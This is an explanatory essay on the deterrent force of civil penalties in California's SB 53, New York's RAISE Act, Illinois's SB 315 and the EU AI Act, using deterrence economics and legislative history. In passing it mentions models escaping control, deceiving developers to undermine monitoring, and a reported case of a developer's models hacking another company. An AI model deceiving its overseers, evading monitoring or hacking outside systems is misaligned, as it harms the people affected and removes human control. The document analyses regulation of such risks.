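# Whether civil penalties in AI testing laws can deter the largest developers

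## The testing laws and the penalties they carry

A civil penalty is money that a company or person pays to the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction and separate from any compensation to victims. Companies that develop the most capable AI models can now face civil penalties in California, New York and Illinois for breaching duties set by state law, and the European Union can fine them for breaching similar duties. The best-known of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, and xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

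The duties cover testing in a broad sense. A developer has to find out what a new model could do if dangerous people used it or if it acted on its own, and then publish or report part of what it found. The state laws mostly let the developer design its own tests and then require it to follow the tests it described, while EU law makes the testing itself compulsory. Regulators can therefore punish different failures under the state laws than under EU law.

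### What the three states require

The state laws share most of their wording. They all define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that each had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

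The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

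California's law, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It mainly requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which states how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten matters, including how the developer sets the thresholds at which it would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, uses outside testers, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

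Each new or substantially modified frontier model needs a transparency report by the day of release. A large frontier developer's report must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, but statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

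New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a first version in 2025 and replaced it in 2026 with the text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The amendment replaced a test based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, and it cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. The requirements for the framework and the transparency report and the ban on false statements closely follow California's, although a New York framework must describe the developer's methods "in detail". A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, a much shorter deadline than California's.

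New York also created an office for the purpose inside its Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, so developers' duties could grow without a new statute. Every large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the office, naming its major owners and contact people, and must pay a share of the office's costs.

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring a yearly independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, formally titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It bars any financial interest between auditor and developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the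 audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the sections on frameworks, reports and truthful statements, and how good its internal controls are. The statute does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether it is safe to release.

The Illinois duties begin in two stages. Disclosure statements and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audits follow on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The statute sets no separate starting date for transparency reports or for incident reports, which are due within 72 hours, so on a plain reading both begin in 2027 with the rest of the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws together a de facto national standard, since developers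 will offer their models in these states as well as everywhere else.

### Which failures carry a penalty

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a required document in compliant form, makes a false statement the law prohibits, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own framework. New York penalizes the same failures, and Illinois also penalizes failing to have an audit. In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and its size depends on the severity of the violation.

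Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test whether each new model can help with dangerous pathogens. If the developer releases a model without using them, it has broken its own framework, and California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A competitor whose framework assigns such tests to its own staff commits no violation by releasing a similar model that only its staff have tested, as long as its transparency report is truthful about who did the testing.

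SB 53 does not forbid a developer to release a model after a bad assessment. If the developer's framework permits the release and the developer reports the assessment honestly, the release is lawful under the Act. A developer may also weaken its framework. It has to publish the change and give a reason, but no official has to accept the reason. The California Legislature declared in the bill's opening findings that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the risks, but it did not turn that finding into a duty backed by a penalty.

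The penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it does not face the million-dollar penalties.

Developers also don't have to report some alarming events. The theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to a loss of control. Two other categories cover some of the remaining events. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The other is a model deceiving its developer to undermine monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that escaped control and damaged only a few computers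 would probably fall under neither category, unless it had deceived its developer in the process.

California's SB 53 separately protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. SB 53 does not provide for injunctions anywhere else, and the New York and Illinois Acts contain no injunction clause. But all three laws leave existing remedies intact, so the authorities can still use older, more general statutes.

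### How the amounts add up

California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, including repeat violations. New York's law, as codified in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois sets the same limits as New York. If one failure breached all three laws, and each court counted it as a single violation, a developer would owe at most $3 million the first time and $7 million each time after that.

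None of the statutes defines what counts as one violation, so it is unclear how courts will count them. A transparency report that omits four required summaries could be one violation or four. A framework breach that lasts six months could count once or many times. The New York and Illinois laws also do not specify whether a "subsequent" violation must come after a court has ruled on the first, or whether a second count in the same lawsuit is enough.

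If a large frontier developer operates in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, or leaves false information in one uncorrected, the state's emergency management agency may impose a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, after notice and a hearing. New York gives its new office the same power. Since lawmakers in both states set a daily penalty for disclosure violations but not for breaches of the main duties, a developer could argue that they did not intend the larger penalties to multiply by the day, though a court might disagree.

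### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of AI, and a few of its articles deal with general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if more than 10^25 computing operations were used in training it. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Commission is reviewing it. The category has no revenue test.

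The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of these models to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously or get past its safeguards. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against intrusion. They can rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Providers that follow neither the code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

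EU law would therefore treat the developer from the earlier example differently. If it released a model with systemic risk and did no adversarial testing, it would breach Article 55 regardless of what its own framework promised. But Article 55 still leaves much to judgement, because it doesn't set a number of tests or a score that a model has to reach.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, handles supervision. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself, bring in independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, a power with no equivalent in the state laws.

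The European Commission's *Article 101* sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the Act's rules for these models, gives a misleading answer to a request for information, refuses access or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. It must first find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The American penalty clauses have no such condition, so on paper a state attorney general has less to prove about a missed report than the Commission does. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The fines took effect a year later, on 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

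| Law | Main duty | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Higher for repeats? | Injunctions in the statute? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report assessments and incidents; make no false statements | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | No | Only for retaliation against whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, with incident reports in 72 hours | Attorney General | $1 million for the first violation | Yes, to $3 million each | No | 1 January 2027 |
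| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney General | $1 million for the first violation | Yes, to $3 million each | No | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| New York and Illinois, disclosure statements | File a current and correct statement | The New York office; the Illinois agency | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid assessment | No, but it grows daily | No | 1 January 2027 |
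| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing; mitigate risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fixed step; gravity and duration count | No court injunction, but the Commission may request restriction, withdrawal or recall | Duties 2 August 2025; fines 2 August 2026 |

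### Setting the penalties against revenue

Whether a $1 million penalty is large depends on the developer's revenue, and two kinds of revenue figures are easy to confuse. Alphabet and Meta are listed companies and file audited annual accounts. For OpenAI and Anthropic, press reports usually give an annualised rate, which scales up revenue from a recent month or quarter to a full year and often comes from unnamed sources. If a company is growing fast, that rate can far exceed its revenue over the previous twelve months.

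The state laws count actual gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), so SpaceX's revenue helps determine whether xAI is a large frontier developer. The revenue test determines only which companies the penalty clauses cover. The penalty cap is the same for a company just above the threshold and for one a hundred times its size.

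The table below shows how long a company of a given size takes to bring in revenue equal to each state cap. The revenues are illustrative round numbers, not estimates for any particular developer, and the first is the legal threshold. The EU's 3% equals about eleven days of revenue for any company large enough that 3% of its revenue exceeds the €15 million minimum.

| Annual revenue | Time to earn $1 million | Time to earn $3 million |
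|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 17.5 hours | 2.2 days |
| $10 billion | 53 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| $50 billion | 11 minutes | 32 minutes |
| $100 billion | 5 minutes | 16 minutes |
| $400 billion | 1.3 minutes | 4 minutes |

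## How the chance and size of a penalty deter a company

To judge whether a penalty would deter a company, economists compare the penalty with what the company gains by breaking the rule. The company's revenue alone does not show whether a $1 million penalty would be enough. A small penalty can stop a breach that saves the company almost nothing. Even a very large penalty can fail if the breach is worth more or if nobody is likely to discover it.

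### When a breach pays

Most of the theory goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that people break a law when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and money in some other way (reprinted in *Crime and Punishment*, 1974). His argument requires only that offenders' costs and benefits differ from other people's, not that offenders have unusual characters or upbringings. It is more plausible for a company, which routinely estimates what its decisions will cost, than for a burglar, for whom it may be crude.

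Write b for the company's gain from a breach, F for the penalty, and p for the chance that the authorities both find the breach and punish it. The company gets b for certain and pays F with probability p, so it pays pF on average. Economists call pF the expected sanction. A company that cares only about the average amount of money complies when

pF ≥ b.

Dividing both sides by p gives the smallest penalty that deters the breach:

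F = b/p.

The chance of a penalty, p, is the chance that an attorney general learns about a breach multiplied by the chance that a known breach ends in a penalty. If the first is 40% and the second is 50%, p is 0.2.

Suppose the developer that promised tests by outside biologists could gain $20 million by skipping one, mostly because it could start selling the model sooner. If the chance of a penalty, p, is 0.2, the penalty must reach $100 million to offset that gain. A $20 million penalty would cost the developer $4 million on average and leave it $16 million ahead.

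If a developer gains $20 million by skipping a test and has a 20% chance of being penalized, the penalty must reach $100 million for the expected sanction to match the gain. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which makes the expected sanction $200,000 and deters only violations that gain less than that. Even if the developer were certain to pay $1 million, it would still gain $19 million overall. To reach $100 million, a court would have to find a hundred violations in one skipped test, and the statute doesn't say how to count them. In the EU, a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover reaches $100 million once a company's turnover is about $3.3 billion.

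| Chance of punishment (p) | Penalty needed to deter a $20 million gain | Largest gain a $1 million penalty can deter | Largest gain a $3 million penalty can deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| 50% | $40 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| 20% | $100 million | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| 5% | $400 million | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 1% | $2 billion | $10,000 | $30,000 |

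Revenue still matters because it affects b. If a new model brings in $10 million a day, a test that delays its release by two days costs $20 million in sales. For a developer selling ten times as much, the same delay costs $200 million, and the penalty would have to be ten times larger to deter that developer. A company that thinks it is in a race may value those two days even more. But a breach costs a company more if customers leave after a scandal or a court order interrupts sales, which reduces the penalty needed.

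Developers release models repeatedly, so one that keeps breaking the law is more likely to be penalised at least once. George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970) points out that an offender who commits n offences has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of at least one conviction, where p is the chance of conviction for each offence. If p is 0.2, a developer that skipped the test on five releases would have a 67% chance of at least one penalty. Each breach would still be profitable if the penalty were too low. But Stigler expected p to rise after each conviction, because the authorities learn the offender's habits.

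### Trading inspections for larger fines

The condition depends only on the product pF, so a 20% chance of paying $100 million deters as much as a 10% chance of paying $200 million or a 1% chance of paying $2 billion. Raising p costs the public more than raising F, because it takes investigators, lawyers and court time, while a fine mostly just moves money from the company to the state. Becker concluded that, for offenders who are indifferent to risk, society loses least when p is very low and F is very high.

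In the simplest model in Polinsky and Shavell's *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), the best fine is the offender's entire wealth, because no offender can pay more than it owns. Polinsky and Shavell also thought that actual fines were often far too low. In 1995 the US tax authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns and usually added a 20% penalty to any tax wrongly left unpaid, so someone who underpaid by a dollar could expect to pay about two cents. They wrote that fines for corporate health and safety violations were "frequently minuscule in relation to corporate assets".

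The theory itself gives reasons to avoid extreme penalties, such as confiscating a company over a late report. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high, in which case raising the size of the penalty, F, lowers the chance of it being imposed, p. A judge might similarly be reluctant to count one skipped test as a hundred violations. For a risk-averse offender, facing a small chance of a ruinous fine is also a harm in itself. This probably matters less for a listed company, whose shareholders can spread their money across many firms, than for a person.

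One investigation can also uncover many kinds of breach. An attorney general who studies a developer's framework and reports might find a missing date or a fabricated test result. Enforcement intensive enough to catch the fabrication will also catch the missing date, so a modest fine is enough to deter omitting the date. Polinsky and Shavell show that in this situation fines should rise with the harm and reach the maximum only for serious offences. The state laws also tie the penalty to the severity of the violation, although their caps limit the fines for the most severe ones.

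### Stopping the breach or charging for the harm

A penalty of b/p is meant to stop the conduct altogether. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, had the same aim when he wrote that a punishment must outweigh the advantage of the offence. Economists often prefer to start from the harm, h, and set the penalty at

F = h/p.

A harm-based penalty makes a company pay, on average, for the harm it causes, so the company breaks the rule only when its gain is larger than the harm. Suppose a factory can haul its waste to a disposal site for $3 million or release it and do $1 million of damage. Under a harm-based penalty, the factory releases the waste and pays, which leaves society $2 million better off than if it had hauled the waste away. A gain-based penalty would have made it haul the waste.

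Both formulas contain the multiplier 1/p, which makes up for the breaches that go unpunished. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, applied this reasoning to private lawsuits. They argued that courts should ordinarily award more than the victim lost only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If an injurer does $10 million of harm and has a one-in-four chance of having to pay, it should pay $40 million when a court holds it liable, including $30 million in punitive damages. A company that did the same harm but could never have hidden it should pay just $10 million, whatever its size.

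*Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) compared three ways of setting penalties and found that the multiplier formula, harm divided by the probability of a penalty, generally didn't give the best amount under two of them. Under one, the best penalty was never higher than the formula's, and under the other it could be higher or lower.

Whether a penalty is based on the offender's gain or on the harm done doesn't matter when the harm always exceeds the gain, because either penalty then stops every offence. Otherwise, the choice depends partly on whether an offender's gain should count as a benefit to society. Stigler doubted that it should, and asked what evidence there was that society values the satisfaction someone gets from arson. The gain from releasing an AI model early is different because customers may benefit from the model too. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*,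 treated both penalties as special cases of a broader rule that sets the punishment equal to the net cost of changing punishments just enough to produce one more crime. That cost can be higher or lower than the damage the crime does.

The penalty for skipping a required test is hard to base on harm, because the untested model may turn out to be harmless or may help someone kill thousands of people. The authorities could penalise the skipped test, or wait and penalise the disaster if it happens. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a chemical tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. If punishment is certain, a $1 million penalty for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million penalty for a spill. A small company that couldn't pay $10 million may be able to pay $1 million, but to set the smaller penalty someone has to estimate the chance of a rupture.

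For a frontier model, that estimate is much less reliable. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 billion of damage, the figure in the states' definition of catastrophic risk. If skipping a test raises the chance of it by one in a thousand, the expected harm is $1 million, and with p at 0.2 the penalty should be $5 million. If skipping the test raises the chance by one in ten, the penalty should be $500 million. A court would have little basis for choosing between those figures. It could avoid the estimate by waiting for the catastrophe, but people might have died by then, and the damage could exceed everything the company owned.

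A developer's gain from skipping a test is easier to establish, because its own records should contain the laboratory's price, the planned release date and the sales forecast. However, a penalty based on that gain could force a developer to run a $20 million test that prevents only $1 million of expected harm. Under the state laws, a developer can avoid this by openly removing a test it considers pointless from its framework. It therefore has little justification for breaking a promise that is still in the framework, and a penalty designed to stop such breaches altogether seems more suitable. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act does not let developers remove a test in this way, so the European Commission has more reason to consider how much danger a missing test created.

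Either kind of penalty deters only what the rule counts as a breach. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a rule that requires a factory to install a scrubber, a device that removes pollutants. If an inspector can't easily tell whether anyone cleans the scrubber, the factory will install it and neglect it. Similarly, if a developer promises outside testing in its framework without specifying how much, it could give the biologists two days with the model and owe no penalty.

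### Problems with very high penalties

A penalty should leave an offender some reason not to do something worse. Economists call this marginal deterrence. Stigler wrote that if a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000.

Under the testing laws, a developer could face a smaller expected penalty for lying about a skipped test than for admitting it, even though lying may be the worse offence. If a developer skips a promised test and admits it in its transparency report, it will almost certainly pay the penalty for breaking its framework, F. If it claims to have run the test, it commits a second violation, with penalty L, but its chance of punishment stays at 0.2. The average penalty for lying is then 0.2 × (F + L), which is less than F if L is less than four times F.

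With both penalties at California's maximum, admitting the omission costs $1 million and lying costs $400,000 on average. Raising both caps tenfold would increase the temptation to lie, because admitting would cost $10 million and lying $4 million. Even if a New York court treated the lie as a later violation and imposed $3 million for it, lying would cost only $800,000 on average. To deter lying, lawmakers would have to raise the penalty for concealment faster than the penalty for the original breach, or the chance of discovery would have to rise.

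High penalties can also cause overdeterrence, meaning they suppress useful conduct along with breaches. This depends heavily on how clear the duty is. If a developer knows exactly which test it must run, and courts never make mistakes, it can avoid the penalty by running the test, so even a penalty far above the harm does no damage. Overdeterrence becomes a problem when a careful developer might have to pay anyway.

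Suppose the authorities investigate one developer in five and the penalty is $100 million. Courts wrongly clear 20% of guilty developers that come before them and wrongly penalise 10% of innocent ones. A guilty developer then expects to pay $16 million and an innocent one $2 million. Breaking the rule adds only $14 million to the developer's expected penalties, so the developer again saves money by skipping the $20 million test. Both kinds of mistake weaken deterrence, as Polinsky and Shavell show, because they narrow the difference between what guilty and innocent developers expect to pay.

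Mistakes also give companies a reason to do more than the law requires when they can't tell exactly what it requires. New York requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", and a developer unsure how much detail is enough might add tests that reveal little or hold back a safe model. It might also reduce its framework to a few promises it is certain to keep, which would protect it from penalties but tell the public less. SB 53 reduces this risk by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith from its rule on false statements, and the EU does so by fining only intentional or negligent violations.

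### The managers who decide

Becker's condition treats the company as one decision-maker. In practice, an executive or a product manager decides whether to skip a test, and the shareholders pay the penalty. Suppose a manager will receive a $500,000 bonus for releasing a model on time. If the authorities punish the company for the skipped test, she expects to lose her job and $2 million in earnings. With p at 0.2, her expected loss is $400,000, which is less than the bonus, so she skips the test. A $100 million penalty is just enough to deter the company in this example, but it has no effect on her unless the company passes some of it on to her.

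A company can deter its own employees from violations by taking back bonuses, dismissing people who ignore the framework or requiring a senior executive to approve each release. A larger penalty gives the board more reason to set up these controls. The controls work less well if the case takes three years and the manager responsible has already left. The company also can't recover $100 million from an employee. Criminal law partly solves this problem with prison, which can deter people who have too little money to pay an adequate fine, but a civil penalty carries no prison term.

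Managers can also be too cautious. A manager who owns few shares gets little of the profit from a release and could lose her career over a scandal, so she might delay a model that the company has good reason to sell. People who dislike risk are easier to deter, and a manager with one job usually has more reason to dislike risk than shareholders with many investments. Whether she takes too much risk or too little depends on how the company pays her and what it punishes.

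### Higher penalties and less monitoring

Becker's condition also assumes that the authorities set p and keep to it. They may instead lower it to save money once companies seem to be complying. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, model an enforcer that repeatedly decides how closely to monitor companies or people, who respond to the monitoring they expect.

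Suppose an inspection costs the enforcer $1 million, and a breach that it fails to stop costs the public $10 million. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if at least 10% of companies break the rule. If fewer do, the enforcer stops inspecting and breaches become more common. If more do, it inspects every company and the breaches stop, which removes the reason to inspect. These responses make the breach rate settle at 10%.

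Now suppose that a breach gains a company $2 million and the penalty is $10 million. If the chance of inspection is 20%, a company can expect to do equally well by complying or breaching. If lawmakers double the penalty to $20 million, a 10% chance is enough. The enforcer then halves its inspections and saves money, but the breach rate stays at 10%. If the enforcer could commit to inspecting slightly more than 10% of companies, none would break the rule.

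Che and colleagues add a risk that changes over time and that the enforcer can't observe directly. Chances to break the rule arise only in periods of high risk, such as when a new accounting loophole is in use, and the enforcer can be sure it is in such a period only when it catches someone. In the model, an enforcer that uses its past records to monitor only when monitoring seems worth the immediate cost does no better than one that ignores its records, because it stops monitoring when the danger seems to have passed and doesn't notice when the danger returns. Under both policies, raising the penalty doesn't change the number of breaches.

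The result changes if the enforcer also values the information it gains from monitoring. It then continues some monitoring through quiet periods and monitors more than the immediate benefit would justify. Companies expect this and commit fewer breaches, and a higher penalty reduces breaches further. The advantage disappears if companies can see the enforcer's detection records, because they can then adjust their conduct to its current suspicions.

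The model assumes a large population in which no single offender affects future monitoring. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, and each would expect a proven breach to bring years of closer monitoring. That could deter a developer even from a breach that would be profitable in the model. But an enforcer may respond to a higher penalty by monitoring less often, regardless of how many companies there are.

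Illinois has partly removed that choice by requiring an independent audit every year, whether or not officials are worried. New York makes large frontier developers pay part of the cost of its new office. If that lowers the state's cost of checking them, it could reduce breaches in a way that a higher penalty would not. In the example above, halving the enforcer's cost of an inspection to $500,000 would halve the breach rate to 5%.

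## The view that million-dollar caps are a cost of doing business

Several critics of the state laws believe the largest developers could pay a million-dollar penalty and carry on as before. In Becker's terms, they think the gain from a breach, b, far exceeds the expected sanction, pF. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* accepts that the penalty gives California some leverage, but warns that it "may prove trivial relative to the revenues and market capitalizations" of the companies covered. It adds that the Attorney General, who alone can enforce SB 53, has hundreds of other priorities, which would also keep p low. The New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes under New York's RAISE Act "modest".

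In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, the San Francisco Public Press compares California's $1 million cap with the combined value of the five Bay Area companies it expected the law to cover, nearly $5.7 trillion in September 2025. It also divides the $1 million by the 50 victims of a catastrophe to get $20,000 per life. That figure misdescribes the penalty, because California punishes a developer for breaking its own framework or failing to report, not for the deaths. Victims' families could still sue for compensation, which might be far larger.

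Some politicians want much heavier sanctions. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, said in September 2026 that anyone who creates an AI that does illegal things should face liability or criminal sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright have introduced a second version that would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. The bill was still in the Senate Rules Committee in early November 2026, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*.

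Other critics are less concerned with the size of the penalty than with enforcement and coverage. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group expects the state to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that gap a mistake, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). A higher cap would not have helped, since a developer owes nothing for conduct that the law leaves out.

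### How the caps fell

Early bills in both California and New York tied the penalty to the cost of training the model. California's was SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in 2024. If a model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million.

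Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and took no account of how people used them. The size of its penalties was not his reason, and he wrote in his veto message that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, originally set tiered penalties of up to $10 million. Amendments in September 2025 replaced the tiers with a single cap of $1 million per violation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the cut among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. The committee's analysis called the final penalty "much more lenient" than the one in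 SB 1047.

It isn't clear who asked for the lower cap. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had provided technical assistance and Wiener had talked with TechNet, a technology trade group. A few days after the bill passed, Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff said they couldn't answer questions about who had made individual edits.

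In a joint letter, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that even $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error". They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a breach before facing a penalty.

New York's penalties fell in two steps. An early version of the RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to 5% of total computing costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million instead. City & State (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul then opened negotiations with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word. The New York Law Journal says she pressed for much lower penalties, and the two sides settled on $1 million and $3 million.

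The sponsors won some concessions in return, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the new office. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, they presented the $3 million cap for repeat violations as an improvement on California's law, whose reduced cap had become the starting point for New York's.

### What a developer gains by shortening its tests

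Whether these caps are too low depends on what a developer gains from a breach. A developer that cuts a test short saves the cost of the testing and can start selling the new model sooner. Its gain is roughly

b = C + d × (R ÷ 365) × s × m,

where C is the testing cost saved, d the number of days saved, R annual revenue, s the share of revenue that depends on the new model, and m the share of that revenue left as profit after computing and other costs that rise with sales.

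A developer with annual revenue of $70 billion takes in about $192 million a day. If 5% of that revenue depends on a new model, releasing the model two weeks early brings in about $134 million. To offset that, California would have to impose about 134 penalties of $1 million if punishment were certain, and about 670 if the chance of punishment were 20%.

Those figures overstate the gain because the developer must pay for the computing power that serves its customers. If it keeps half the revenue as profit, the two weeks are worth $67 million. The 5% is only an assumption, and the profit would change in proportion to it, from about $13 million at 1% to about $268 million at 20%.

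Automated tests can be cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, mostly of ordinary skills such as coding and web browsing, for about $40,000 in total. Hiring outside biologists or security experts to test a model for weeks costs much more, but developers rarely publish those costs. The table below assumes $5 million for an expensive set of tests and $100,000 for a cheap one.

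The estimate depends most on whether an early release creates extra sales or only brings them forward. If a business customer signs a one-year contract two weeks later, the developer still receives the same amount. At a 10% annual return, the wait costs only about $260,000 on $67 million of profit. But if a successor will replace the model on a fixed date, or customers will sign with a rival in the meantime, the developer loses the two weeks of sales for good.

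| What two weeks' delay would do to sales | Testing cost saved | Total gain from skipping the tests | $1 million violations needed if punishment is certain | Violations needed if p is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lost | $5 million | $72 million | 73 | 361 |
| A quarter lost, the rest postponed | $5 million | $22 million | 22 | 110 |
| All postponed | $5 million | $5.3 million | 6 | 27 |
| All postponed | $100,000 | $360,000 | 1 | 2 |

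The critics are right about the first three rows unless courts count many violations. In the last row, one penalty outweighs the gain if punishment is certain, and two are enough if p is 0.2. This fits the view of Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute. She told San Francisco Public Press that even a low fine sends a message to technology companies, which would have no reason to comply without a financial penalty. She could be right about duties such as a cheap test that hardly delays a release.

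The original $10 million cap would not have changed the result for the most profitable breaches. With all the sales lost and p at 0.2, the state would still have needed 37 violations. The cap would have mattered more in the third row, where three violations would have been enough instead of 27.

The caps weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in the state laws, would earn about $480,000 in profit from two weeks of early sales. A $1 million penalty would exceed that profit if it were certain to be imposed, but the developer might still save money by skipping an expensive test.

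All these figures hold only if the developer has no lawful way to release the model just as early. Under SB 53 it often has one because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, it can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy. In that case, breaking the law saves the developer only the embarrassment of explaining the change in public, which may be worth much less than $72 million.

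Developers feel pressure to cut safety work. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic warned that, without the law, companies could face growing incentives to reduce their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete.

### How courts count violations

The best reply to the critics is that the caps apply to each violation, so a developer could owe far more than $1 million. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the California Court of Appeal upheld civil penalties of $1,250 each that totaled about $302 million.

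California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, an implant that surgeons use to treat incontinence and other pelvic conditions. The trial judge found that the company had misled doctors and patients about the risks. The state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its False Advertising Law each allow civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Neither law defines what counts as one violation. Courts decide case by case, and they have considered the kind of conduct, the number of victims and how often the company repeated it.

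The judge counted deceptive communications, including printed marketing materials and the instructions packed with the devices. The same communication could count once under each statute. He arrived at about 275,000 violations, set the penalty for each at half the maximum, and ordered the company to pay about $344 million.

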